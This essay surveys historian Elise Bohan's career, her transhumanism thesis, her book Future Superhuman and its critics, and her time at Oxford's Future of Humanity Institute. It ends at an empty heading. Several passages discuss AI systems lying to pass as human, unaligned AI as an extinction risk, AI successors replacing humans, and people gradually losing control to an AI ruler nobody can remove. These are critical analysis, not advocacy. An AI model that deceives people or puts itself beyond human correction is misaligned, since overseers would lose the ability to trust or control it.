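# Elise Bohan: From Big History at Macquarie to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

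## Big History and the doctoral thesis on transhumanism

Elise Bohan is an Australian historian who writes about the long-term future of humanity and the role artificial intelligence may play in it. She completed her doctorate at Macquarie University in Sydney in 2018 with a history of transhumanism. She published the book *Future Superhuman* in 2022 and worked as a senior research scholar at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024. She trained in Big History, the study of the past as a single account from the Big Bang, about 13.8 billion years ago, to the present. Some of her biographies call this field macrohistory.

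Bohan came to AI through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Many transhumanists hope that this will eventually lead to posthumans, beings changed so much that they no longer count as human. AI could help people change themselves in this way, but it could also become a successor that surpasses them. The second possibility overlaps with the study of existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One such risk is unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values or interests.

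### How Big History works

David Christian, who founded the field, began as a historian of Russia and later supervised Bohan's thesis. In *The Case for "Big History"*, Christian (1991) argued that the time scale on which historians should work may be the whole of time. He reasoned that nobody can fully understand the last few thousand years without understanding the far longer period when everyone lived by hunting and gathering. That period makes sense only in light of the species' evolution over millions of years, which is itself part of the history of life on Earth. This chain of explanation stops at the beginning of the universe, because cosmologists can roughly date it but can say nothing about what came before.

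Christian's main illustration is economic growth. The historian E. L. Jones had gathered evidence of growth over 5,000 years, and his working assumption was that a propensity for growth is widespread in human societies. Christian extended the period to 250,000 years, a compromise figure for the age of *Homo sapiens*, and used population as a proxy for productivity. He roughly estimated that there were perhaps 2 million people at the start and 10 million by 10,000 years ago, a growth rate of less than a thousandth of one per cent a year. The population then rose to about 200 million by 2,000 years ago and to nearly 5 billion when he wrote. Growth therefore occupies about 4 per cent of the species' history, and spectacular growth only the last 0.2 per cent. What looks normal over 5,000 years looks like an aberration over 250,000, which raises the question of why humans, a large mammal, suddenly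 began to multiply like a plague species.

This view leaves out detail. A graph of 250,000 years can't show individual reigns, wars, inventors or decisions. Christian replied that detail is always relative to the question, so some questions need a telephoto lens and others a wide-angle one. That seems right, but the long view is still much better at showing that a change was abrupt than at showing what caused it. It also makes historians depend on other people's expertise, since no one can master cosmology, geology and biology as well as history. Christian accepted this too, and pointed out that scholars in every field already borrow from specialists.

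Christian suggests that the take-off was caused by what he calls collective learning. *What is Big History?* describes this as the human capacity to share ideas so precisely, and in such volume, that knowledge accumulates from one generation to the next. Later generations therefore know more than earlier ones, not just different things. He thinks this drives human history much as natural selection drives the history of other living things. The idea matters for Bohan's work on transhumanism because it puts technology at the centre of human history from long before computers.

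Christian fits 13.8 billion years into a course by dividing them at eight thresholds: the Big Bang, the first stars, new chemical elements, the Earth and solar system, life, *Homo sapiens*, agriculture and the modern revolution. *An Introduction to Big History*, the OER Project's school version, defines a threshold as a moment when specific ingredients come together under the right "Goldilocks Conditions" to make something new and more complex.

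Spier (2022), in *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History*, wants colleagues to abandon the scheme. Fred Spier taught Big History in Amsterdam and worked closely with Christian from the mid-1990s. He complains that nobody has set out criteria for what counts as a threshold, so it is unclear why agriculture qualifies but the use of fire, complex life and computer networks do not. From the fourth threshold on, the scheme narrows from the universe to one solar system, and it ends with a single species whose history fills, by Spier's reckoning, at most 0.05 per cent of the whole. He also objects that the scheme tracks rises in complexity and neglects its decline and disappearance. When he raised such doubts in private, defenders told him that the choice of thresholds was indeed arbitrary but worked well in teaching. That is a reasonable defence of the scheme for a lecture course, but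 a much weaker one if somebody wants to use the sequence to predict what comes next.

As early as 1991, Christian thought that very long trends might let historians drop their old taboo on discussing the future. He warned that accelerating growth cannot continue indefinitely, because it would soon lead to infinite population and consumption. He thought historians could usefully ask which mechanism would slow that growth, and when.

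If humans are one stage in a longer process, a historian can reasonably ask what the next stage will be, and that question leads to Bohan's subject. In *The Ninth Threshold*, her supervisor, Christian, gives as his best guess a "conscious planet", on which billions of people shape the Earth's future by deliberate choice. He is optimistic about this future, in which humans remain more or less as they are now, whereas Bohan expects a posthuman stage. They worked from the same 13.8-billion-year story but expect different next stages, so the story alone can hardly settle which of them is right.

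### Student, tutor and science writer

Bohan first studied English literature. At about 21 she saw *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and she later did doctoral work under Christian at Macquarie's Big History Institute. Her schooling had done little to prepare her for this work. Bohan (2019) recalls in *How Big History Could Change the World for the Better* that she left high school without knowing how old the Earth is or how living things are related.

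She found the same gap in her own students. In 2016 and 2017 she taught alongside Christian on MHIS115, Macquarie's 13-week first-year introduction to Big History, which usually drew between 150 and 300 students. Most of her students were humanities majors, and many told her they had hated science at school. Most could not explain natural selection at the start, and students kept asking throughout the course whether evolution was "just a theory". The tutors covered the Big Bang to the present and then the future, asking, among other things, whether humans are wise enough to handle the technologies they have invented. Many students wrote on their feedback forms that the course had changed their worldview. Bohan acknowledges that this is anecdotal and that she cannot say how much the students retained.

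During the same years, she also wrote for the general public, including the introduction to *Big History*, an illustrated book published by Dorling Kindersley in 2016, and articles for the website Big Think. Big Think's *Elise Bohan* page, from her time as a doctoral student, lists her interests as AI, bioengineering, technological unemployment and the evolutionary future of the species. Her articles there covered self-driving cars, a chatbot intended to become superintelligent, ways for people to merge further with technology, and whether Pluto is a planet. She also covered Zoltan Istvan, a libertarian transhumanist who was running for governor of California on a promise to conquer ageing and death. These articles are short news items, not research, but they show that she was following transhumanism as a current political and technical movement while she wrote its history.

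### The thesis

*A history of transhumanism* (Bohan, 2018) is 414 pages long and has three parts. Bohan wrote it in Macquarie's Department of Modern History, whereas philosophers and transhumanists themselves had done much of the earlier writing on the movement's origins.

The first part covers what she calls proto-transhumanist ideas, from the Scientific Revolution to the late twentieth century. Scholars have a fairly settled list of proto-transhumanists. The list in Critical Posthumanism, an online reference work, includes the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, the scientist J. D. Bernal and Julian Huxley, who arguably coined the word "transhumanism" in something like its modern sense. Any such list is hard to limit, because almost anyone who ever wished for a longer life or a better mind could qualify.

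Bohan first worked through the debates about Friedrich Nietzsche for her thesis, and returned to them during her Oxford years in an article called *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*. In it she counts at least eighteen articles and book chapters on whether he was a forerunner of transhumanism, and concludes that the fuss is largely unwarranted. She starts from a definition in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which says that transhumanists want to use technology to fundamentally improve the human condition. She then looks for any passage in which Nietzsche clearly champions using technology this way, and reports that no one in the debate has produced one. Nietzsche's Superman overcomes humanity, but Nietzsche doesn't say how, and he may have meant the idea as a joke.

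The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, by contrast, has argued that Nietzsche's philosophy and transhumanism share a structure, since both treat humanity as unfinished, and that Nietzsche might well have welcomed genetic engineering. Bohan answers that a man who died before a technology existed might have approved of almost anything, and that the burden of proof lies with Sorgner. She does accept one direct influence, on Max More, who co-founded the extropian movement in the late 1980s. More has said that Nietzsche shaped his founding essays, one of which quotes *Zarathustra*. But More too concedes that Nietzsche seemed to see no role for technology. Bohan concludes that Nietzsche was a "weak proto-transhumanist" who deserves a brief mention in histories of the movement.

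This is a sensible rule for keeping a history to a manageable size, and it makes her judgements easy to check. But the definition comes from the transhumanists' own FAQ, so the movement has in effect decided what counts as its own prehistory. A thinker who contributed the wish to surpass humanity but left the means to others will always count as marginal under this rule.

The second part of the thesis follows the modern movements. The extropians were the first large and influential one, and Bohan cites her thesis when she describes their love of pithy quips, controversial statements and blunt declarations. Max More arranged their principles so that the initials spelled "BEST DO IT", and then "BEST DO IT SO" once he had added spontaneous order in 1992. The extropians were almost always strongly libertarian, hostile to the state and openly atheistic. Bohan also finds that mainstream groups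 and their leaders no longer share this bold style, and that transhumanism in the twenty-first century is not exclusively atheistic. A reader who knew only the extropians of the 1990s, or only the journal articles of the 2000s, would get a lopsided idea of what transhumanists are like. Bohan suggests that Sorgner relied only on the journal articles when he contrasted transhumanists' sober style with Nietzsche's.

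The thesis changes character in its third part, "Why transhumanism matters". Bohan argues that transhumanist ideas and technologies have become fundamental features of the modern world, and that "we should take them very seriously" because they could profoundly influence the human future. The first claim is historical, and readers can test it against evidence about fields such as medicine and computing. The second is advice to pay attention to transhumanism, which falls short of advice to become a transhumanist. Even so, historians of a movement such as Chartism would not normally feel obliged to advise their readers about it.

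Bohan went further in a 2019 article on teaching, published the year after her doctorate, arguing that societies should openly rank some kinds of knowledge above others and put Big History near the top. She writes that every choice to teach one thing is a choice not to teach another. Her life would be measurably worse if electricity or modern medicine vanished overnight, she says, but not if all trace of Shakespeare did, though she insists that she loves his work. She also argues that voters who distrust science are less likely to vaccinate their children or support planning for pandemics, and that this raises existential risk. Her argument is weakest where it connects a first-year course to the behaviour of whole electorates. Her evidence for that connection is the feedback forms, and she says herself that Big History is unlikely to be a panacea.

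### Was it the first history of transhumanism?

Bohan presents the thesis as "the first book-length history of transhumanism". Big Think used the same phrase while she was still writing it, and Griffith Review's *Elise Bohan* page uses it for the finished work. Writing NSW's *Elise Bohan* page makes a larger claim, calling it "the world's first in-depth history". Authors usually supply biographies of this kind themselves, so the repetition adds no independent support.

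There were earlier histories of transhumanism. Nick Bostrom's *A history of transhumanist thought* (2005) had covered much of the same ground, reaching back past Francis Bacon to the Renaissance writer Pico della Mirandola. But it is a 25-page journal article, and Bostrom is a leading transhumanist.

Hallvard Haug's *Engineering humans* (2016), a doctoral thesis from Birkbeck, University of London, is a closer rival. It is a cultural history of human enhancement, finished two years before Bohan's thesis. Of its five main chapters, one covers eugenics, two cover cybernetics and the cyborg, and two cover transhumanism, the latest of the three approaches. The transhumanism chapters concentrate on "morphological freedom" (liberty extended to the form of one's own body) and on Kurzweil's picture of the universe as computation. Haug is also more sceptical in tone than Bohan. He finds that proponents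 of each approach struggled to define a good enhancement, and that the technologies themselves ended up determining the answer. Bohan's subject is narrower, but she traces it over a longer period.

Journalists had also written books about transhumanists, including Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990) and Mark O'Connell's *To Be a Machine* (2017). These books cover people and projects of their day, with history as background.

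"First" can fairly mean the first full-length scholarly work devoted entirely to the history of transhumanism, from early forerunners through the organised movements to the present. In that sense the claim looks plausible, though proving it would take a search across several languages. "First in-depth history" is harder to defend because Haug's two chapters came earlier. "Book-length" is the right term, since this was a thesis and not a published book.

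### "On becoming posthuman"

Griffith Review, an Australian literary quarterly, published Bohan's essay *On becoming posthuman* on 7 May 2019, after she had completed the doctorate. Bohan (2019) begins by saying that the reader's 185-millionth great-grandparents were fish, then writes, "Your descendants will not be human forever." She argues that biological evolution is no longer the main driver of change in the biosphere. Humans have taken over that role without intending to, and have begun "semiconsciously" to create new kinds of intelligent beings. She borrows the roboticist Hans Moravec's name for them, "mind children", and his expectation that they will match human complexity within the next century and then surpass it, while their human parents fade.

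Bohan herself forecasts that, "barring any major setbacks", people will either end up superhuman themselves or create more advanced posthuman successors that take their place. These outcomes are very different for the people concerned, who in the second case would be replaced rather than changed, perhaps with no say in the matter. Allowing for either outcome makes the forecast more likely to be right, since it then covers most futures in which technology keeps advancing.

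Much also depends on the proviso about setbacks. In her article on teaching from the same year, Bohan worried about pandemics and about leaders who might consider a nuclear first strike, and thought that a change in what people learn might make the difference between survival and extinction. If setbacks on that scale are realistic possibilities, one could be as likely as not, and a reader would want to know roughly how likely she thought it was. Spier's complaint about the thresholds applies here too. Someone who has learned the past as a series of rises will tend to treat a fall as an interruption, when it may be just as much a part of the pattern.

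## The argument of Future Superhuman and its critics

In her 2019 essay, Bohan forecast that humans would become superhuman or give way to more advanced forms of life. She built *Future Superhuman* (Bohan, 2022) on that forecast. In the book, she argues that people already live in a transhuman era, that they must stay on this course if they want a good future, and that the transition will be difficult.

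Bohan calls the present century the transhuman era, in which everything that makes people human, from their bodies to their values, is "poised to be transformed or superseded". She uses "posthuman" descriptively, in its usual sense, and reserves "superhuman" for a posthuman future in its "best incarnation".

Bohan's publisher, UNSW Press, presents the choice as a superhuman future or, "if we blunder, extinction". But her definitions also allow for a posthuman future that goes badly without extinction, such as a permanent tyranny run by machines or a world of digital minds that suffer. Leaving out such futures makes pressing ahead look safer than it is.

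Bohan gives few details of the good version of the future. Late in the book, she expects minds and bodies to become digital and experience to become virtual. But in Booktopia's *Read a Q&A with Elise Bohan, author of Future Superhuman* (2022), she says that a superhuman state would by definition be too far beyond people for them to imagine properly. Most of the book therefore concerns the transition. She wrote the introduction before she took up her Oxford post, and she deliberately left superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, largely aside. In *The transhuman era*, Bohan (2023) recalled that she had felt protected from an AI-saturated world by "the buffer of a couple of decades".

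Two academic journals published reviews of the book. Neil Mudford's *AI, AI, Oh??* (2022), in *Australian Universities' Review*, is long and hostile. Steve Fuller's *Elise Bohan, Future Superhuman* (2023) appeared in *Prometheus*. Ordinary readers, several of them transhumanists, posted many more reviews.

Few of these critics dispute that technology is already changing what it is to be human. Bohan told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, in April 2022 that people twenty years earlier would have found it abhorrent to walk around tethered to a pocket supercomputer. She also mentioned antibiotics, Caesarean sections and in vitro fertilisation as interventions that earlier generations might have thought inhuman. According to BioEdge's *Are we already living in a transhumanist reality?*, the columnist Mary Harrington agrees that society is already transhumanist but thinks the results have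 been bad. Whether it is depends on the definition, since the transhuman era began well before this century if antibiotics count, but has barely started if only rewriting human biology does.

### Why standing still looks unsafe

Bohan's central argument is that humans keep developing technologies that could destroy civilisation, but their minds evolved for much earlier conditions and cannot manage these technologies for long. She argues that wiser minds, either enhanced human or artificial, could manage them, and that people should therefore build such minds.

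Bohan told RNZ that humans have had nuclear weapons for only about 70 years and got "very lucky" in the Cold War. They are now adding advanced AI and the ability to engineer new pathogens cheaply. She doesn't believe that a civilisation can safely keep weapons of this kind indefinitely.

Time matters so much here because even a small annual risk accumulates. Suppose that the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe is a constant 0.1 per cent a year (an invented figure, not Bohan's). The chance of getting through *n* years is then 0.999 to the power of *n*, so the chance of a catastrophe at some point is about 9.5 per cent over 100 years and about 63 per cent over 1,000.

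Standing still leaves the yearly risk at 0.1 per cent, and pressing ahead helps only if the new technology lowers it. Suppose the transition doubles the yearly risk to 0.2 per cent for fifty years, after which wiser minds bring it down to 0.01 per cent. The total risk over 1,000 years is then about 18 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for standing still. If the wiser minds never arrive and the yearly risk stays at 0.2 per cent, the total is about 86 per cent. In both cases, people alive during the first fifty years face a 9.5 per cent risk over that period, compared with 4.9 per cent for standing still. Bohan's case is therefore much stronger for someone who cares about the next thousand years than for someone who cares mainly about the next fifty.

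Nobody knows the yearly risk of nuclear war, and the Cold War is little help in estimating it. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance of 70 years without a nuclear war is 93 per cent, and if it is 1 per cent, the chance is still 49 per cent. Bohan may be right that humans were very lucky to avoid one, but the same record would be unsurprising if they had been only slightly lucky.

This part of the argument has nonetheless persuaded many readers. David Wood, a transhumanist writer who reviewed an advance copy on Goodreads, was convinced that staying as we are is not viable and that we cannot return to a simpler form of civilisation. Mudford also accepts that there is a dire need to face existential problems such as climate change and nuclear war, but he disagrees with Bohan's diagnosis and her proposed solution.

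### Ape brains, or a lack of will?

Bohan blames evolution for people's failure to manage what they have made. She told RNZ that humans are "very limited ape-brained creatures" suited to the Palaeolithic, who were never going to be good at global diplomacy. Her best example is the failure to act early on climate change. One chapter of the book is titled "Unfit custodians of the future".

Mudford finds the condemnation extreme and one-sided. He points out that people no longer live as they did in the Palaeolithic and have mostly adapted to the new ways of living they invented. Collective learning, which Bohan's supervisor made central to Big History, supports Mudford because it lets a species become much better at running its affairs while its brains stay roughly the same. Bohan could answer that weapons improve in the same way, and faster than the institutions that restrain them. That may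 well be true, but she needs to show it, and climate change is only one case. In 1987, governments run by people with the same brains agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the agreement worked. Substitutes were available and relatively few firms stood to lose, which suggests that the size of the interests involved matters at least as much as the age of the brain.

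Bohan concludes that the world needs minds "less tribal, myopic and self-interested than our own", and that inventing them is the most important task of the century. She told Booktopia that there are too many complex global problems and "not enough bandwidth" to solve them, so adding intelligence is necessary as well as exciting. In the RNZ interview, she said she expected AI to speed up drug and materials discovery and to find new methods of farming, manufacturing and geoengineering.

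Mudford's main objection is that all this is advice, and that a lack of good advice is not what holds people back. People knew decades ago that they should cut carbon dioxide and methane emissions, and they knew how, but "the will to change was not" there, he writes. They delayed for many reasons, including the large profits in fossil fuels and agriculture.

Bohan has more of an answer than Mudford allows. Besides giving people better advice, she wants to change their "animal programming" by altering their bodies and minds, so that decision-makers would want different things. She also argues that people who expected to live for centuries would give more weight to distant consequences, because they would live to suffer them. And some of the inventions she expects from AI would make the right choice cheaper, so it would take less willpower.

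These replies are not equally good. People have to want to be less short-sighted before they accept treatment for it, and the most short-sighted will presumably be the last to volunteer. Longer lives could change people's decisions only once people expected to live longer, which is too late for dangers due within decades. Cheaper alternatives are the best reply, at least for climate change, where clean energy that undercuts coal removes much of the need for sacrifice. But that requires only fairly ordinary technology, so it gives no reason to build minds wiser than human ones. It also helps much less with nuclear weapons, which governments keep for reasons other than cost.

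Mudford also asks what purpose merging with AI or creating machine successors would serve. If the purpose is advice, he cannot see why anyone should fit AI into individual people or create a new species of machines when a couple of supercomputers would do. If the purpose is to outvote everyone else, there would be far too few enhanced people. This is a gap in Bohan's argument, because she moves between AI as a tool, AI as part of people and AI as a successor, and the case for one does not carry over to the others. For example, a model can find new drugs without having authority over anyone.

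### The problem of building wiser minds safely

Mudford also doubted that suitable AI would exist in time. He reasoned that Bohan must mean artificial general intelligence, AI able to do roughly whatever a human mind can, and noted that no computer had yet passed the Turing test. That was fair in 2022 but is now out of date. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran two randomised, pre-registered experiments in which each participant talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then picked which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, reached 56 per cent, and the old chatbot ELIZA reached 23 per cent.

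This removes one of Mudford's reasons for doubting that the technology would come, but it doesn't show that the technology is wise. A machine passes the test by persuading someone of a falsehood, and Mudford had separately predicted that a general AI would discover the advantages of lying, as children do at about three. He also argues that an AI that did not turn to lying should not count as general. That confuses an ability with a habit, since many people who could lie successfully choose not to. Still, anyone who wants to hand important decisions to an AI would need a way to distinguish honest AIs from those that lie well.

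Bohan knows that building such minds is dangerous. She lists unaligned AI among the existential risks, alongside nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and she told RNZ that releasing machines whose decisions people can't fully understand has "inherent dangers". In the book she quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "the good guys" have to succeed on the first try while other people work on the easier problem of building an AI, safe or not.

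Mudford uses this point against her. He argues that nothing stops all sorts of people from producing all sorts of AI, some of it harmful. Getting everyone to accept one beneficial design would take a degree of cooperation that humans have rarely shown. If they could cooperate that well, they could almost certainly solve their existential problems without an AI-run world.

The most serious difficulty for Bohan's argument is that she says human minds are unfit to manage dangerous technology, yet relies on them to safely develop perhaps the most dangerous technology of all while competing with one another. Her evidence that humans are unfit is therefore also evidence that they are less likely to succeed.

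The difficulty may not be fatal. Mudford says that people able to cooperate on AI could solve everything else the same way, but he is too quick, because doing one hard thing well for twenty years could be easier than behaving well for ever. A person with no self-control may still manage to give the car keys to a friend once. The comparison works only if the danger ends once the wiser minds exist, and if there is time to get them right. To show that, Bohan would have had to discuss how people might make a superintelligence safe and what would happen if they failed. She chose to leave most of that subject out, so the book offers little support where its argument most needs it.

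### Who should decide

In a 2022 *Guardian* profile, Bohan expressed doubts about regulation. She preferred technologists to politicians as decision-makers, and a non-human decision-maker to either.

Bohan told RNZ that she would rather have people like Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos in charge than any world leader, because they have "some robust understanding of what they are unleashing". The leaders she named included Angela Merkel, who has a doctorate in quantum chemistry. Merkel is an exception, and most politicians do know less about computing than people who run technology companies. But Bohan faults humans for being tribal, myopic and self-interested, and technical knowledge doesn't correct those faults in Musk and Bezos, who have the same ape brains as everyone else and also have money at stake.

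One reviewer on Goodreads made a related point. He thought Bohan's account of what is wrong with the present was excellent, but he could not see why large technology companies would spend enormous sums to give billions of people long, comfortable lives with no useful work to do. He suspected that billionaires who fund longevity research mean it for themselves and their friends. Bohan expects AI to create enough wealth to make a universal basic income affordable, but at present the politicians, whom she trusts less, would have to tax the companies and distribute the money.

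Her preference for a non-human decision-maker fits her diagnosis better, since it at least removes the ape brain. Mudford doubts that anyone would agree to it. "Not me, I can tell you," he writes, and he expects that people would see such a group as a threat and fight it, flee from it or campaign to cut its funding. He may overestimate the resistance, because people rarely hand over control in one visible step. Bohan expects AI to become like electricity, almost invisible inside trade networks, hospitals and homes. Nobody would need to vote for an AI government if officials and managers gradually stopped overruling the AI's recommendations. That makes her scenario more plausible than Mudford thinks, and also more worrying, because people could lose control without deciding to give it up.

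A non-human ruler would also leave people without a way to correct mistakes. Voters can remove a bad government, and regulators can fine a company. Someone who prefers a non-human ruler needs to explain who could remove it, or why nobody would ever need to.

### Life during the passage

Much of the second half of the book is about private life. Bohan introduces AI companions through Mia, an only child whose virtual friend Alexa learns her interests, listens to her and is always available. Mia might keep Alexa into adulthood and even make the companion, by then perhaps male, her life partner. Bohan also discusses sex robots, citing studies and testimonials from owners who value them for more than sex. She writes that to help them through the transition, people "need a gram of soma", the drug that keeps everyone content in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. She told RNZ that AI companions would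 also be wonderful for aged care.

Mudford replies that a friend who never disagrees is a poor one, and hopes that Mia also knows "Suzy from next door", who has opinions of her own. He thought a Turing test would quickly unmask Alexa. Jones and Bergen's result makes that doubtful for a short conversation, though a five-minute test is little evidence about a friendship of twenty years. A companion could also be built to argue, but it is less clear that a company would choose to sell one, since customers may prefer agreement. Huxley's soma is an odd model because in the novel it keeps people from minding a society that they ought to mind. A population soothed in this way would be less likely to notice if the passage were going wrong.

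Bohan expects people to react to life extension with strong aversion at first, perhaps even protests, and then to accept it fairly quickly, as happened with stem cell research. But nearly all her examples are technologies that people came to accept. Human reproductive cloning caused an outcry at about the same time as stem cells, and many countries banned it and have kept the ban. Initial disgust is therefore a poor guide to whether people will later accept a technology.

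Artificial wombs would free women from pregnancy and childbirth, and Bohan also sees them as an answer to falling birth rates. Wood agreed with most of the book but was not convinced by everything in this chapter, "The end of having babies". Raising a child takes about eighteen years, compared with nine months for pregnancy, so a technology that removed only the pregnancy might do little to raise the birth rate.

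Critics also questioned her evidence on these subjects. Sydney Arts Guide complained that the book has no index or footnotes and that its chapter notes are hard to use, which makes it difficult to check claims such as the one that women spend twice as much as men on their looks. It also found the book's outlook very white and Western. On Goodreads, a reader who shared most of her forecasts still found the book "a bit shallow" in its references and arguments. Thin references are understandable in predictions about machines that don't exist yet, but readers need to be able to find the existing evidence for claims about how men and women behave now.

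Her tone annoyed some readers as much as her conclusions. She calls human bodies "meatsacks", and in the preface she invites uncomfortable readers to consider whether their discomfort comes from fear. Mudford objects that this treats disagreement as a sign of cowardice, and he doubts her promise to be "all ears to solid counterarguments and counterevidence". His objection to the preface is fair, because a reader's fear doesn't affect whether the argument is sound, and fear of being replaced may be sensible.

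### Saved or replaced

Bohan's worst case is that humans go extinct and everything they value is lost with them. Humans also disappear in the best case she described to the *Guardian*, in which "humans are done" but intelligence goes on.

Mudford thinks that handing control to a superior species of AI would defeat the purpose of saving humanity. People would become its servants or disappear altogether, which he calls a dystopia. He also sees a contradiction in the idea that hopeless humans should rescue themselves by building something better, since they would then be responsible for their own salvation. Bohan can easily accept that second point, because people can sensibly hand control to something more capable without becoming more capable themselves.

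His question about saving humanity is harder. Bohan's answer depends on what she wants to save. She told Booktopia that what people love most about humanity is "sentience, intelligence, exploration, curiosity, and innovation". A being need not be human to have these qualities. If the list is right, a successor that had all five would carry on what mattered, much as children carry on a family after their parents die. This is why she says that the fate of intelligent life originating on Earth, and not only of humans, is uncertain.

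One problem with this reply is that an artificial mind might have some of the qualities on Bohan's list without the others. It might be highly intelligent and inventive without being sentient, that is, without there being anything it is like to be that mind. In describing her best case, Bohan mentions only that intelligence goes on. If the successors felt nothing, the future would lack sentience, the first item on her list, and would arguably be no better than extinction. So she needs some way to establish that the successors are sentient before humans give way to them.

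The other is that many people do not value humanity only for its qualities. They care about particular people and places, and want their grandchildren to have lives they would recognise as good. Parents would not accept the loss of their child because a cleverer and more curious one was available. Bohan might call this attachment tribal, and perhaps it is, but it is part of what people want, and she is describing their future.

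Her argument for leaving the present state behind doesn't depend on settling this. Someone could agree that the yearly risk is too high and that lowering it requires better tools and judgement, yet insist that humans should still exist at the end.

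## The Oxford post and the public debates

Bohan published *Future Superhuman* while working at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), one of the first academic groups to study the risks of superintelligence. FHI had spent years on the subject, but her book mostly set it aside. During her time there, she defended transhumanism on radio, on podcasts and in front of live audiences. She also began to fear that advanced AI would arrive much sooner than she had assumed.

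### The institute and its closure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. According to the institute's closing statement, he brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study big questions about civilisation, and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures.

Human enhancement, the subject closest to Bohan's own, was the institute's main interest in its early years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's final report, Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls that its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of enhancement from 2006 to 2008. This work was winding down by 2010. Academics and the public were still interested in enhancement, but FHI's researchers had come to think it would matter little over the following years compared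 with global catastrophes and AI. Bohan therefore joined about a decade after the institute had largely moved on from enhancement.

AI became a core subject at FHI partly by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up an AI governance team. Other staff worked on engineered pandemics, how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff.

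FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and according to the institute, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. It still had money. Open Philanthropy, its most important funder, had granted it £13.3 million in 2018, and FHI never managed to spend a large part of that. Sandberg blames rigid rules and slow decisions. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account.

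This is one side of the dispute. Sandberg admits that his history is not unbiased, and the faculty might well describe its rules as ordinary care with other people's money. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough calls FHI "one of the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world", which may partly explain why it fitted so badly into a philosophy faculty.

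### What a senior research scholar did

Bohan was a senior research scholar, one of two job titles on a scheme that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) launched in 2018 for promising early-career researchers. FHI's *Research Scholars Programme* told applicants that research scholars and senior research scholars did much the same work. "Senior" meant already having significant research experience, such as a doctorate. FHI preferred technical backgrounds but thought that historians might also be a good fit.

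Scholars had a salary and a two-year contract, and spent most of their time on projects they chose themselves. Four times a year they could do a six-week research project under a supervisor, and in the second year they chose a larger one lasting three to six months. Each met a personal adviser every fortnight.

Bohan almost certainly belonged to this programme, though this is an inference. Her title fits it, and a biography on the website of the Live Forever Club, which covers life extension, places her in "a cohort of scholars" at FHI without naming the programme.

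The same biography, last updated on 5 March 2022, is the earliest dated evidence of her post. If she was on a standard two-year contract by then, it would have expired by March 2024, just before the institute closed, unless FHI renewed it. Her starting date is harder to establish. FHI still expected to invite applications in 2021, after the hiring freeze had by its own account begun, so the freeze may have allowed exceptions at first.

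Bohan has no known research papers published through the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI's publications list includes none, but its newest entries seem to date from about 2021, so it could easily have missed her work. Her known writing from the Oxford years consists of the book she had begun earlier, the article on Nietzsche and an essay for Griffith Review. None of it is research on how to make AI safe. This was within the terms of her job, because FHI expected every scholar to do some research but allowed many subjects and did not require publication. It also counted talks, teaching and events as useful.

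Her output matters to how much authority she should be given on AI. UnHerd, a British online magazine, billed her as an "Oxford University AI ethicist", but her biographies describe a historian with a doctorate in macrohistory, and the FUTURES Podcast (2022) introduced her as a "macrohistorian". UnHerd's label had some basis, because she spoke in Oxford's Ethics in AI lunchtime seminars on 16 November 2022. The Oxford Talks page *Dr Elise Bohan* lists her talk as "Where Will We Be in A Hundred Years?", a macrohistorian's question. An audience that came to hear an AI ethicist might have expected someone who studies how AI systems behave or how companies should use them.

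### Interviews and live events

Bohan gave most of her interviews around the publication of the book. On RNZ on 24 April 2022, she explained transhumanism by comparing it with humanism. She said humanists use education and the arts to bring out the best in people. Transhumanists want that too, but ask why people should stop there when they also have gene editing and AI. Her first examples were removing single-gene disorders such as cystic fibrosis, tackling cancer and slowing ageing.

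The comparison is helpful, but it understates the difference between curing disease and the movement's aim, which Bohan described as becoming "more and other than human". Curing cystic fibrosis is ordinary medicine, and someone can support it without sharing that aim. The aim needs a separate argument, and in both the interview and the book she argued that unimproved humans cannot manage their own weapons for much longer.

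She also said that new technologies, such as self-driving cars, go through cycles of hype and disappointment because the technical problems turn out to be harder than people thought and because institutions and habits change slowly. But she thought information technology improved fairly steadily, or even accelerated, across these cycles. She expected seamless language processing before long, and OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later. She thought AI could turn out to be the best or the worst thing that ever happened to humanity.

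On 7 May she discussed the book at an online London Futurists event. She also gave interviews that year to the philosopher John Danaher and the writer Sarah Wilson. In October she appeared on the FUTURES Podcast to explain why people should adopt a transhumanist worldview and what is worth preserving about humanity.

The podcast's host, Luke Robert Mason, brought her back for a live event at Kings Place in London on 16 February 2023. The other speakers were Sandberg, her colleague at FHI, and Steve Fuller, the Warwick professor who reviewed her book. The Live Forever Club's *FUTURES Podcast Live* listing advertised a discussion of when uploaded minds, enhanced bodies, robot companions and babies born outside the womb might arrive, and what ethical issues they would create. Both questions assume the technologies are coming. Neither Fuller nor Sandberg was known as an opponent of enhancement,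 but Bohan had faced one on 19 January.

### The debate with Mary Harrington

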